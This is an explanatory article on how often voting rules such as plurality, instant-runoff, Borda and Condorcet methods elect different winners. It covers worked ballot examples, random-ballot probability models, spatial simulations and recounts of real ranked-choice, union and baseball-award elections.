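# How often voting rules pick different winners on real preference data

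## What does it mean for two voting rules to disagree?

A voting rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences over a set of options into one choice. Governments, unions, hiring committees and award juries use voting rules. Companies in effect use them too when they train language models on many people's conflicting judgments. With two options, there is little dispute that the one more than half the people prefer should win. With three or more, different sensible rules can pick different winners from the same preferences.

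Social choice theory, the field that studies voting rules, goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet, who proposed rival ways of counting votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists present-day defenders of both. Theorists have long known that rules can conflict. How often they conflict over people's real preferences is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which ballots researchers collect, which rules they apply and what they count as a disagreement.

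### One hundred ballots

A preference ballot is one person's ranking of the options, and a profile is the full set of ballots in one election. Suppose 100 people rank three options, A, B and C, as follows.

| Number of ballots | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | A | C | B |
| 34 | B | C | A |
| 18 | C | B | A |
| 11 | C | A | B |

All of these ballots are complete, which real ones often are not.

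**Plurality** elects the option with the most first-place votes and ignores lower rankings. A has 37, B has 34 and C has 18 + 11 = 29, so A wins.

**Plurality with runoff** keeps the two options with the most first places, then picks the one that more voters prefer to the other. France elects its president this way by holding a second round of voting, but if voters have ranked the options, we can work out the second round from their ballots. Here C drops out. Of the 29 people who put C first, 18 prefer B to A and 11 prefer A to B, so B wins with 52 votes to A's 48.

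**Instant-runoff voting (IRV)** removes the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next option on that ballot, and repeats until one option has a majority. It is also called Hare, the alternative vote and ranked-choice voting. With three options, it always picks the same winner as plurality with runoff, because removing the last-placed option leaves the top two. So IRV also elects B. With four options, the two rules can pick different winners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 19 voters, in which A has 7 first places, B has 5, D has 4 and C has 3. Plurality with runoff elects A, who beats B by 10 to 9. IRV first removes C, whose three ballots transfer to D, giving D 7 votes to B's 5. It then removes B, whose ballots also transfer to D, and D wins with 12 of the 19 votes.

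The **Borda count** gives an option one point for every option below it on each ballot. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. In the 100-ballot profile, C gets 2 × 29 + 71 = 129 points, B gets 2 × 34 + 18 = 86, and A gets 2 × 37 + 11 = 85. C wins despite having the fewest first places because nobody ranks it last, while 52 people rank A last and 48 rank B last, as the last column of the table shows.

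Condorcet proposed comparing each pair of options to see which one more people prefer. A **Condorcet winner** is an option that beats every other option in these head-to-head counts. In the profile above, C beats A by 63 to 37 and B by 66 to 34, so C is the Condorcet winner. B beats A by 52 to 48, so A, the plurality winner, is a **Condorcet loser**, an option that loses to every other one.

A **Condorcet method** is any rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. These methods differ only in what they do when there is no Condorcet winner. **Copeland's** method scores each option by the number of head-to-head contests it wins minus the number it loses, which gives C +2, B 0 and A −2. **Minimax**, another common Condorcet method, elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest.

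Three less familiar rules turn up in the empirical studies:

- **Bucklin** voting counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on down the ballot. It stops once some option appears on a majority of ballots and elects the option with the highest count at that point. In the example nobody has a majority of first places. Adding second places gives A 48, B 52 and C 100, so C wins.
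- **Baldwin's** method works like IRV but removes the option with the lowest Borda score in each round. A goes first, by a single point, and C then beats B.
- The **Kemeny** rule looks for the whole ranking that contradicts the ballots least. For each candidate ranking, it counts every instance of a person who orders some pair the other way. The order C, B, A contradicts the ballots 34 + 37 + 48 = 119 times, fewer than any other order, so C comes first again.

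The same hundred people have therefore "chosen" A, B or C, depending on who does the counting.

| Rule | Winner | Full order |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | A, B, C |
| Plurality with runoff | B | B, A, C |
| IRV | B | B, A, C |
| Borda | C | C, B, A |
| Copeland | C | C, B, A |
| Bucklin | C | C, B, A |
| Baldwin | C | C, B, A |
| Kemeny | C | C, B, A |

The 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, is a real example of this pattern. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) reports a recount from the ballot data. Kurt Wright had the most first places (2,953), ahead of Bob Kiss (2,586) and Andy Montroll (2,063). The city used IRV, which eliminated Montroll before the final count, and Kiss then beat Wright. But more voters preferred Montroll to Kiss (4,067 to 3,477) and to Wright (4,597 to 3,668),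 and Montroll also wins under Borda and Baldwin. If Wright had not stood, Montroll would have beaten Kiss, so Wright was a spoiler, meaning a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins.

Haensch's *The Story Your Ballot Doesn't Tell* places three imaginary candidates on a left–right line, spreads voters along it according to a 2025 Pew survey of American party leanings, and has every voter rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The left candidate wins under plurality, the right candidate wins under IRV, and the candidate near the centre wins under Borda. Every voter ranks the centre candidate first or second, but too few rank that candidate first for a win under plurality or IRV.

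### Where the rules must agree, and where they need not

Borda and Condorcet pick the same winner in the 100-ballot example, but they don't always. Both use the same head-to-head counts. An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. C's 129 points, for example, are its 63 votes against A plus its 66 against B. Condorcet counts only how many contests an option wins, so the rules can disagree because margins affect the Borda score. An option that narrowly loses a contest gets almost as many Borda points from it as the winner, while one that wins by a landslide gets many more than its opponent.

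In a 21-voter example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner differ. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner because C beats every rival head-to-head, including B by 11 to 10. But B beats D by 21 to 0, while C beats D by only 14 to 7, and B wins the Borda count by 44 points to 38. Whether B or C should win depends on whether the size of a majority should count or only which candidate it favors, and no further fact about the ballots can settle that.

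Borda can never elect a Condorcet loser, though plurality can, as in the example above. With *n* complete ballots and *m* options, the average Borda score is *n*(*m* − 1)/2, because each head-to-head contest splits *n* votes between two options. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than *n*/2 votes in each of its *m* − 1 contests, so it scores below the average and some other option must score higher. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) cites an older theorem by Fishburn and Gehrlein that, among rules that award fixed points for each position on the ballot, only Borda has this protection.

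Baldwin's method repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score. A Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, so the method never eliminates that candidate. Baldwin's is therefore a Condorcet method, at least when the ballots are complete.

If there are three options and one is a Condorcet winner, IRV and Condorcet methods disagree exactly when that winner has the fewest first places, as *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) states. IRV then eliminates it in the first round. Otherwise it reaches the final round and wins, because that round is a head-to-head contest. The condition holds for C, with 29 first places in the 100-ballot profile, and for Montroll, who came third in Burlington.

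### Majorities that go in a circle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner at all. Take three people with these rankings:

- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

Suppose three people are choosing among A, B and C. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each person ranks the options in a consistent order, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option a rule elects, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

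Voting rules can also disagree when there is a cycle. No option is then a Condorcet winner, so even Condorcet methods can give different results. For example, the cycle remains if the three people are replaced with groups of 40, 35 and 25. Plurality, IRV, Baldwin, minimax and Kemeny then all elect A, Borda elects B by 110 points to 105, and Copeland returns a three-way tie because each option wins one contest and loses one.

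Cycles are uncommon in public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 ranked-choice elections from across the United States and found a Condorcet winner in all but two. Cycles still matter, despite being rare, because they are the simplest case of a general obstacle that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in 1951.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states the theorem for procedures that turn individual rankings of more than two options into a collective ranking. No such procedure can simultaneously accept every possible combination of rankings, always return an ordering without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and compare any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Every rule in the table above therefore breaks at least one condition that looks reasonable by itself, and a defender of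 any other rule can always point to that failure.

Arrow's theorem concerns what can happen in at least one preference profile, not how often it happens. A rule that can fail one of Arrow's conditions might do so in one election in ten or one in ten thousand.

### Counting disagreements

To measure how often rules disagree, researchers apply each rule to the same collection of profiles and compare the results. The ballots stay fixed, although people might have behaved differently under another rule. Calia and colleagues, for example, counted each person's first-ranked candidate as their plurality vote, but accepted that people might choose differently if they knew they had only one vote. Candidates might also campaign differently or not stand. The results therefore show how often two ways of counting the same ballots differ, and are weaker evidence of what would have happened if a city or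 union had adopted the other rule years before.

The most common measure is the *pairwise agreement rate*, the share of profiles in which two given rules elect the same option. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's data site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, presents these rates in a "similarity matrix", with one row and one column per rule. A study must also decide how to handle ties. Boehmer and Schaar, in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), break them by a fixed order of the candidates. Around 5% of their elections had tied winners, and ties were more common where there was no Condorcet winner.

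A stricter measure is the share of profiles in which *all* the rules being compared elect the same option. This share cannot exceed the lowest pairwise agreement rate, because it excludes every profile on which any two rules disagree.

*Condorcet efficiency* measures a single rule against a standard. It is the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner in which the rule elects that winner. Profiles without one are excluded, so two rules could both score 100% and still disagree on every excluded profile. Copeland and Kemeny both score 100% by construction. Some papers also count a "weak" Condorcet winner, which beats or ties every rival, so their calculations can include more profiles.

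Condorcet efficiency also limits how often two rules can disagree. If one rule elects the Condorcet winner in 95% of the profiles that have one, and another does so in 93%, they can disagree in at most 5% + 7% = 12% of those profiles, because they agree whenever both elect the Condorcet winner.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same data. In the 452 single-seat political elections that Calia and colleagues processed, all the methods elected the same candidate in 88.1%, and Baldwin and plurality agreed in 88.9%. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 98.4% of the elections that had one. Depending on the measure, someone could truthfully report that voting rules disagree in about one election in eight or in about one in sixty. Much of the gap comes from plurality, which in these data differs from the other rules more often than they differ from each other.

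A rate therefore means little without the list of rules compared. On the 100-ballot profile, a study that compared only Borda, Copeland and Kemeny would find complete agreement, while one that compared plurality, IRV and Borda would find three different winners. The eight rules in the table form 28 pairs, of which 11 agree.

Adding rules also affects the two kinds of rate differently. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covered about 4,000 elections, included plurality, plurality with runoff, IRV, Bucklin, several versions of the Borda count and various Condorcet methods. Closely related rules like these tend to raise the average pairwise agreement, since they mostly agree with each other, but each added rule can only lower the share of elections in which every rule agrees or leave it unchanged. A difference between two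 studies' headline figures may therefore reflect which rules each study included.

### The same winner or the same ranking

All the measures so far compare only winners. Most rules also produce a full ranking. Borda and Copeland rank options by score, and IRV ranks them in reverse order of elimination. Only the winner matters in a mayoral election, but a committee that wants a shortlist, or anyone who publishes a league table, needs the rest of the ranking.

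Two statistics compare full orders. *Kendall's* measure counts the pairs of options that the two orders place in opposite ways. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs. If *d* of them are reversed, the correlation is

τ = 1 − 4*d* / (*m*(*m* − 1)).

*Spearman's* correlation works from positions instead. For each option, take the difference between its positions in the two orders and square it; if the squares add up to *S*, and there are no ties, then

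ρ = 1 − 6*S* / (*m*(*m*² − 1)).

Both statistics range from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders, and values near 0 mean no relation. In the 100-ballot profile, the plurality order (A, B, C) is the reverse of the Borda order (C, B, A), so both equal −1.

Neither statistic gives the top position any special weight, so both can easily contradict the agreement rate. Suppose one rule orders five options A, B, C, D, E and another orders them A, E, D, C, B. The winner is the same, which counts as full agreement in a study of winners. Yet six of the ten pairs are reversed, so Kendall's τ is −0.2, and Spearman's ρ is exactly 0. Rules can also pick different winners when their orders are similar. Plurality and IRV elect different options from the 100 ballots, A and B, but their orders differ only in that pair, so Spearman's ρ is +0.5.

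The gap also appears in real datasets. Boehmer and Schaar applied several rules to a large collection of rankings from sources such as sports seasons, music charts and comparisons of cities, most of which are not votes in the usual sense. Agreement on the winner ranged from 74% of cases for Borda and plurality to 96% for IRV and plurality with runoff. For full orders, only Kemeny, Borda and Copeland had average Spearman correlations above 0.5 with one another. On the city comparisons, most of the rules produced uncorrelated orders.

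Part of the explanation is that more options make more pairs to disagree about. Three options make 3 pairs, and fifteen make 105. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) found the same effect in American municipal elections, where a single rule, applied to separate portions of one election's ballots, tended to produce less consistent rankings when there were many candidates. The other part is that some rules use little information about the options lower in the ranking. With few ballots per option, many options get one first place or none, so plurality has almost nothing to order them by. Boehmer and Schaar suggest this partly explains why they did not find the high correlations between full rankings reported in earlier studies, which had fewer candidates and far more voters.

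## How often would the rules disagree if rankings were random?

Before ranked ballots became available in large numbers, theorists had to use randomly generated ballots to study how often voting rules disagree. They worked out, by mathematics or simulation, which candidate each rule would elect. The results depend heavily on how the ballots are generated.

### Random voters and random tallies

Under **impartial culture**, each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways. Under **impartial anonymous culture**, every possible tally of how many voters choose each ranking is equally likely.

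Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture produce very different elections. For example, a million voters might choose between two candidates, A and B. Under impartial culture, each voter decides by coin toss, so A's share of the vote falls between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time. Under impartial anonymous culture, A's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

### From votes to volumes

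An advantage of impartial anonymous culture is that its probabilities can be calculated as volumes. With three candidates, an election result consists of the share of ballots for each of the six possible rankings. These shares add up to 1, so the set of all possible results is a five-dimensional solid. A beats B if the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB make up more than half the ballots, and A beats C if ABC, ACB and BAC do. Each condition makes a flat cut through the solid, and the part that satisfies both has 5/16 of the volume. In a very large electorate, A is therefore the Condorcet winner with probability 5/16. The same is true of B and C, and there can be only one Condorcet winner, so the probability that one exists is 15/16, or 0.9375.

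With four candidates there are 24 rankings and the solid has 23 dimensions. With five there are 120 rankings and 119 dimensions, and exact calculation was out of reach until Bruns and Ichim (2023), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, used an algorithm that adds and subtracts the volumes of simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. Calculating plurality's Condorcet efficiency alone required more than 39 billion simplices and a computing cluster. The results below are for very large electorates and complete ballots.

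| Probability under impartial anonymous culture | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | 0.9375 | 0.8384 | 0.7526 |
| Plurality elects it, if it exists | 0.8815 | 0.7426 | 0.6143 |
| Plurality with runoff elects it, if it exists | 0.9685 | 0.9117 | 0.8322 |
| Borda elects it, if it exists | 0.9111 | 0.8706 | 0.8544 |
| Plurality and plurality with runoff agree | 0.8767 | 0.7545 | 0.6734 |

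As the number of candidates grows, the share of elections in which the rule elects a Condorcet winner falls fastest for plurality. With five candidates, that share is only 46%, because often there is no Condorcet winner and often plurality fails to elect the one there is. The share falls much less for Borda, which is below plurality with runoff when there are fewest candidates but above it when there are five.

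With three candidates, the runoff figure also applies to IRV, which therefore fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 3.15% of the elections that have one. Bruns and Ichim also calculated how often the Condorcet winner has the fewest first places and got the same figure, because IRV with three candidates fails to elect the Condorcet winner only when that candidate is eliminated first.

Head-to-head majorities are less likely to produce a consistent ranking of all the candidates than a Condorcet winner. With five candidates, they produce a consistent full ranking only 53% of the time, so nearly half of these random elections contain a cycle, though often below first place. If voters can rank candidates as equal, in any pattern except a tie among all of them, the chance of a Condorcet winner among four candidates rises slightly, from 0.838 to 0.884.

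### The same questions with dice

Impartial culture needs different mathematics, but one of its figures takes only a few lines. A voter who prefers A to B has a two-in-three chance of also preferring A to C, which makes the correlation between the two preferences 1/3. In a large electorate the two head-to-head margins behave like normal variables with that correlation, and the probability that both favour A is

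1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.3041.

Multiplying by three gives a probability of 0.9123 that a Condorcet winner exists. The same reasoning gives 0.8245 for four candidates and, by numerical integration, about 0.749 for five. All three are close to the impartial anonymous culture figures.

Under impartial culture, plurality and IRV elect different candidates in about 24.5% of three-candidate elections. This figure is six times a probability given in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* as a step in a longer proof. The paper puts the chance that A leads B and B leads C in first-place votes, yet B beats A in the final round, at about 0.0408, and the candidates can be ordered by first-place votes in six equally likely ways. Under impartial anonymous culture, the two rules disagree in 12.3% of elections, half as often.

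Most of that gap comes from elections in which one candidate has more than half the first places, because plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method must then elect that candidate. Such a candidate exists in 9/16 of three-candidate elections under impartial anonymous culture and in practically none under impartial culture. In the elections without a majority candidate, plurality and IRV disagree 28% of the time under impartial anonymous culture, which is no lower than the rate under impartial culture.

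The same calculation casts doubt on the steep decline across the table. With four candidates, impartial anonymous culture produces a majority winner in only about 2% of elections, and with five almost never, because shares spread over so many rankings (120 with five candidates) tend to even out. Real voters need not spread out this way, so a good part of the apparent effect of adding candidates comes from the model, which makes landslides rarer as candidates are added.

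### Why uniform random ballots exaggerate disagreement

Under impartial culture, every candidate is close to tied with every other. With a million voters and three candidates, each candidate gets about 333,333 first places, give or take about 470, and a typical head-to-head margin is around 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate. Plurality, Borda and IRV count different parts of the rankings, so with such small random margins they often pick different winners.

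Adding voters doesn't eliminate the disagreement. If the number of voters quadruples, the typical gap between candidates doubles in votes but halves as a share. This happens in every count, so the rate of disagreement settles at a fixed level. Calia and Sivek simulated uniform random ballots for five candidates and between 100 and a million voters in *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections* (working draft, October 2023). Plurality and IRV elected the same candidate in 55% of runs, Borda and Baldwin in 76%, and Baldwin and IRV in 82%.

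Even a slight shared preference would break the tie. If each of a million voters had a 51% chance of preferring A to any given rival, A's expected margin over each rival would be 20,000 votes. That is twenty times the standard deviation, so A would almost certainly be the Condorcet winner. Real electorates lean far more than that. If the 538 American elections in *BallotRank* had each had just three candidates and tallies drawn from impartial anonymous culture, about 34 would have lacked a Condorcet winner, whereas only two actually did.

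For this reason *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* treats impartial culture as something like a worst case. But disagreement was more common in its simulations of divided electorates, so it depends on the shape of the electorate as well as on near-ties. With complete ballots and three candidates, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 2.8% of elections under impartial culture, 8.9% when voters formed two equal camps on a line, and 12.1% when they were split that way on two separate issues.

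### Voters and candidates on a map

In spatial models, each voter and candidate has a position, either on a left–right line or on a map with several issues as its axes, and voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that on a line, with complete ballots and no exact ties, the median voter's favorite candidate is always the Condorcet winner. Cycles are also impossible on a line under these conditions, but the rules can still pick different winners.

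Suppose voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with candidates L at −0.6, M at 0 and R at 0.5. If voters prefer nearer candidates, L gets 35% of first choices, M 27.5% and R 37.5%. Head-to-head, M would beat R by 62.5% to 37.5% and L by 65% to 35%. But IRV removes M first, which is known as a centre squeeze, and R then beats L by 52.5% to 47.5%.

Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, show that more extreme voters can either worsen or ease the squeeze on a centrist when, as in their model, the candidates on each side are drawn from the voters. More extreme voters are less likely to put a centrist first, but they also supply more extreme rivals, who leave the centrist more room. The centrist gains if only the voters who are already far out move farther out, but loses if everyone moves away from the middle. Atkinson and Ganz think the second case is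 closer to recent American experience.

With two or more issues, cycles are possible but rare. Calia and Sivek placed 10,000 voters and four candidates on a two-issue map and left off each ballot any candidate more than twice as far away as the voter's favourite. A Condorcet winner existed in 99.9% of 1,000 runs. When there was one, IRV elected that candidate 94% of the time and plurality 80%. With six candidates, a Condorcet winner still existed in 99.1% of runs, but IRV's rate fell to 84% and plurality's to 63%. Cycles can therefore explain very little of the disagreement in these simulations. IRV and plurality, which both start from first places, sometimes fail to elect a Condorcet winner even when one exists, and they fail more often when there are more candidates.

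### Simulations built on surveys

All of these electorates are invented. Some newer studies take voters' positions from surveys but still simulate the elections. The largest source is the Cooperative Election Study (CES), an American academic survey with more than 50,000 respondents. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, used its party identification questions to place voters on a line in each state, picked four voters at random as candidates, and had everyone rank all four. Their electorates mostly had two peaks, well away from the centre, and IRV winners tended to be farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners were.

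Hill's defence of IRV, *Shaky political "science" misses mark on ranked choice voting*, quotes their result that IRV selected the Condorcet winner in only 60% of the simulated elections. Hill contrasts this with 99% in actual elections and takes the gap as proof that the simulations are divorced from reality. That goes too far, since a simulation can identify a real mechanism while getting its frequency wrong. But the way the model chooses candidates probably contributes to this very large gap. It picks four voters at random from a polarised electorate, and these will often include several serious contenders competing for the same voters, whereas real ballots usually include some candidates with little support.

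McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. They placed voters by how liberal or conservative the voters said they were, which gave most states a distribution with three peaks. They also made two-peaked versions by moving many self-described moderates towards the party they favoured. For each combination of state, version and voter behaviour, they simulated 100,000 elections with three candidates and 100,000 with four. More than 99% of these elections had a Condorcet winner.

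They give a rate of disagreement between IRV and the Condorcet method in only one setting. In Michigan, with three peaks, four candidates and their full set of realistic behaviours, the two rules elected different candidates in about 35% of elections. By comparison, under impartial anonymous culture, plurality with runoff, a close relative of IRV, fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 9% of four-candidate elections that have one. Fitting a model to survey data nearly eliminates cycles, but it does not necessarily make the rules agree more often.

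Most of their results instead measure the winner's average distance from the median voter on a line of length 1. These are the averages across all states for four candidates and two-peaked electorates.

| Voter behaviour | Condorcet winner's distance | IRV winner's distance | How much farther out IRV's winner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks all four | 0.101 | 0.142 | 41% |
| Voters misjudge candidates' positions | 0.101 | 0.141 | 40% |
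| Voters far from every candidate stay home | 0.140 | 0.182 | 30% |
| Voters cut ballots short at random | 0.129 | 0.152 | 18% |
| Voters rank only candidates near them | 0.144 | 0.148 | 3% |
| Misjudging, staying home and ranking only near candidates together | 0.173 | 0.183 | 6% |

Partial ballots bring the two rules' averages together, almost entirely by moving the Condorcet winner outwards. To see how this can happen in the L, M and R example, suppose that L's and R's supporters rank only their favourite, while M's supporters rank everyone. L's supporters no longer count for M against R, so R now beats M by 37.5% to 27.5%, with the rest expressing no preference. R still beats L. R is therefore the Condorcet winner on these ballots, and IRV also elects R, so the rules now agree even though no voter's opinion of M has changed.

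However, two methods can have similar average distances and still elect different candidates. In the Michigan setting with 35% disagreement, the average distance was 0.116 for IRV and 0.122 for the Condorcet method, but IRV more often elected candidates who were somewhat liberal or in the middle, while the Condorcet method more often elected somewhat conservative ones. McCune and colleagues conclude that the differences between the methods largely disappear under realistic behaviour. This is true of how moderate the winners are, but it does not establish how often the methods elect different candidates.

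How much partial ballots narrow even the gap in distance depends on why people leave candidates off. McCune and colleagues adjusted both kinds of truncation so that roughly a third of voters ranked only one candidate, as in American ranked-choice elections. The remaining gap was 3% with one kind and 18% with the other. They know of no thorough study of why real voters stop ranking where they do. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* simulated more than half a million Senate elections from a different survey, the American National Election Studies. It included partial ballots among its scenarios and still found a consistent gap in performance between Condorcet methods and the other rules.

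## How often do the rules disagree in public elections?

Voting rules disagree much less often in real public elections than in random or spatial models. Plurality and IRV elect different candidates in about 5% to 7% of ranked-choice elections, and IRV fails to elect a Condorcet winner in about 1% or 2%. Most of these elections used IRV or its multi-seat version, and researchers have recounted the ballots under the other rules.

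### How often IRV misses the Condorcet winner

The largest collection comes from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, whose 2025 report covers about 4,000 ranked elections, about 2,000 of them political. The companion site, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 elections from the United States, 327 from Australia and 1,128 from Scotland. The Institute found that IRV and Condorcet methods agree "an overwhelming amount of the time", and concluded that the choice between them makes little practical difference. Volić, Schultz and McCune, who worked on the study, wrote in a 2025 article for The Conversation that IRV misses a Condorcet winner less than 1% of the time.

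IVN, a news outlet that campaigns for electoral reform, reports in *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (2025) that the Institute also ran more than 60 million simulated elections. Condorcet methods looked slightly better than IRV in the simulations. The Institute still prefers IRV because it considers IRV easier to run and explain.

More than half of the political elections are Scottish council elections, which are an awkward test of single-winner rules because most of them fill three or four seats. They use the single transferable vote, the multi-seat version of IRV. A party that hopes to win two seats runs two candidates, who split its first-place votes, and a candidate won a majority of first places in only 13 of the 1,128 elections. The researchers therefore also analysed a condensed version of the data with one candidate per party, though voters had still cast those ballots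 to fill several seats.

In two smaller studies, IRV missed the Condorcet winner in 7 of 450 political elections (Calia and colleagues, a Condorcet efficiency of 98.4%) and in 2 of 181 American elections, or 1.1% (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*). The two American misses were the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington and the August 2022 special election for Alaska's seat in the House of Representatives.

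Graham-Squire and McCune left out every election in which one candidate had a majority of first-place votes. Plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods always agree in such elections, so including them would lower the rate of disagreement. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that American cities and states have held at least 100 such elections. Adding 100 would lower the rate to 2 in 281, or 0.7%, which is consistent with the Institute's "fewer than 1%".

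The rate in Calia and colleagues' data is higher (1.6%), even though their collection includes one-sided races. It also includes elections from Dublin, Glasgow and the British Labour Party. Because they don't list the seven misses, it is hard to tell whether the extra ones come from outside the United States or from the way they processed the ballots. With counts this small, two or three elections can double or halve the rate.

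These studies are also not independent of each other. Of the 182 elections in Graham-Squire and McCune's database, 147 come from earlier work by McCune and McCune. Graham-Squire and McCune used a public repository of American ballots collected for FairVote, an organisation that promotes ranked-choice voting, and so did Calia and colleagues. David McCune co-wrote both American studies and worked on the Institute's report. The studies' results match closely partly because they share ballots, so the match is weaker evidence about places that have never held a ranked election.

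### Plurality and the other rules

Most disagreements involve plurality. The table shows how often each pair of rules elected different candidates in Calia and colleagues' 452 political elections and in 69 elections held by trade unions and similar organisations. The rows that include the Condorcet winner leave out the two political and three union elections that had none.

| Rules compared | Political elections | Union elections |
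|---|---|---|
| Plurality and Baldwin | 11.1% | 26.1% |
| Plurality and Borda | 8.6% | 23.2% |
| Plurality and the Condorcet winner | 7.3% | 18.2% |
| Plurality and IRV | 6.9% | 20.3% |
| Baldwin and IRV | 6.6% | 18.8% |
| Baldwin and the Condorcet winner | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Borda and IRV | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Borda and the Condorcet winner | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| Baldwin and Borda | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| IRV and the Condorcet winner | 1.6% | 1.5% |

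Plurality and IRV disagree at a similar rate in a larger set of ballots. Olson's *RCV Election Data* collects 382 files containing more than 15 million votes. In 20 of the files (5.2%), the IRV winner was not the candidate with the most first-place votes.

The 2008 race for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, is a typical case, in which the plurality winner differs from the IRV winner, who is also the Condorcet winner. With three candidates left, Bunney had 118,690 votes, McCarthy 92,208 and Goings about 77,400, so IRV eliminated Goings. Among Goings's supporters, 44,138 had ranked McCarthy next, 13,602 had ranked Bunney next, and the rest had ranked neither. McCarthy therefore won by 136,346 votes to 132,292. According to the ballot table in Graham-Squire and McCune, McCarthy would also have beaten Goings head-to-head, by about 120,000 to 105,000.

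Baldwin's method always elects the Condorcet winner when ballots are complete, but here it missed 26 of 450 Condorcet winners, compared with 7 for IRV. Calia and colleagues explain that the guarantee fails when voters leave candidates unranked. Borda scores then depend on how many points a short ballot gives, and a Condorcet winner can have the lowest score in some round.

Short ballots also affect how often Borda agrees with plurality. McCune and McCune applied plurality, plurality with runoff, IRV, Condorcet, Bucklin and two versions of Borda to more than 200 American elections. They concluded that the choice of rule matters less often than much of the theoretical literature suggests. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, report that the lowest agreement rate McCune and McCune found was about 76%, between plurality and one version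 of Borda. Calia and colleagues found a rate of 91% for plurality and Borda.

Much of that gap probably comes from the scoring. Calia and colleagues gave a voter's first choice full points no matter how short the ballot was. Another common version of Borda gives only one point to a candidate ranked alone, so voters who rank a single candidate have much less influence. Those voters have full influence under plurality, so this version will tend to disagree with plurality more often.

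Unlike the other main rules, Borda can also defeat a candidate whom most voters rank first, which is the usual objection to it. Fox and Bruyns applied five versions of Borda to 421 American elections held between 2004 and 2023. They found that this happened rarely under some versions and never under others.

Calia and colleagues also counted spoilers in 444 elections. Plurality had spoilers in 29 (6.5%), Borda in 8 (1.8%), IRV in 5 (1.1%) and Baldwin in none. The plurality figure is close to the 6.9% of political elections in which plurality and IRV disagree. The two are closely connected because, if the plurality winner loses in IRV's final round, removing the other candidates would make IRV's winner the plurality winner too.

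By this count, spoilers were about six times as common under plurality as under IRV. Volić and colleagues' figure of "up to 15 times" is the top of a range, so it doesn't conflict with this result. The sixfold figure is the better guide to ordinary elections because it comes from counting real ones.

Calia and colleagues also studied 27 elections that filled 98 seats, using multi-seat versions of plurality, Borda, IRV and Baldwin. About 89% of the winners would have won under every rule. Plurality and IRV agreed on 96% of the seats, a higher share than in the single-seat elections, and Borda and Baldwin agreed on all of them. These are shares of seats, so the share of elections affected could be larger. The 89% implies that about 11 of the 98 seats depend on the rule, and those seats could be spread over as many as 11 of the 27 elections.

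### Unions and baseball writers

Almost every pair of rules disagreed two to three times as often in the union elections as in the political ones. All the rules agreed in 85.4% of the 521 elections combined. They agreed in 47 of the 69 union elections (68%) and in 88% of the political ones.

The exception is the comparison between IRV and the Condorcet winner. They differed in one of 66 union elections, which is almost the same rate as in political elections, but with so few cases the true rate for unions could be several times higher.

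Calia and colleagues suspect that the political collection contains more one-sided races. One example is the 2020 Democratic presidential primary in Hawaii, which Joe Biden won easily after his last remaining rival, Bernie Sanders, withdrew while people were still voting. Every sensible rule elects the same candidate in a race like that, so the rules will agree often in a collection with many such races.

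One study compared the top two Borda scores in 430 elections to test whether Baldwin and IRV disagree more often in close races. The two rules elected different candidates in 25 elections, most of which were among the closest. In all 25, the runner-up's Borda score was at least half the leader's. The rules also agreed in many close races, so a near-tie allows disagreement but doesn't make it likely.

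In Calia and colleagues' data, the rules agreed most often on ballots from the Baseball Writers' Association of America, which chooses its annual award winners with variants of the Borda count. A ballot for most valuable player, for example, gives 14 points for first place, 9 for second, 8 for third and so on down to 1 for tenth. In 72 of 77 sets of award ballots (93.5%), all the rules studied picked the same player, who also won under the association's own scoring. In two of the other five, the rules failed to agree only because plurality produced a tie.

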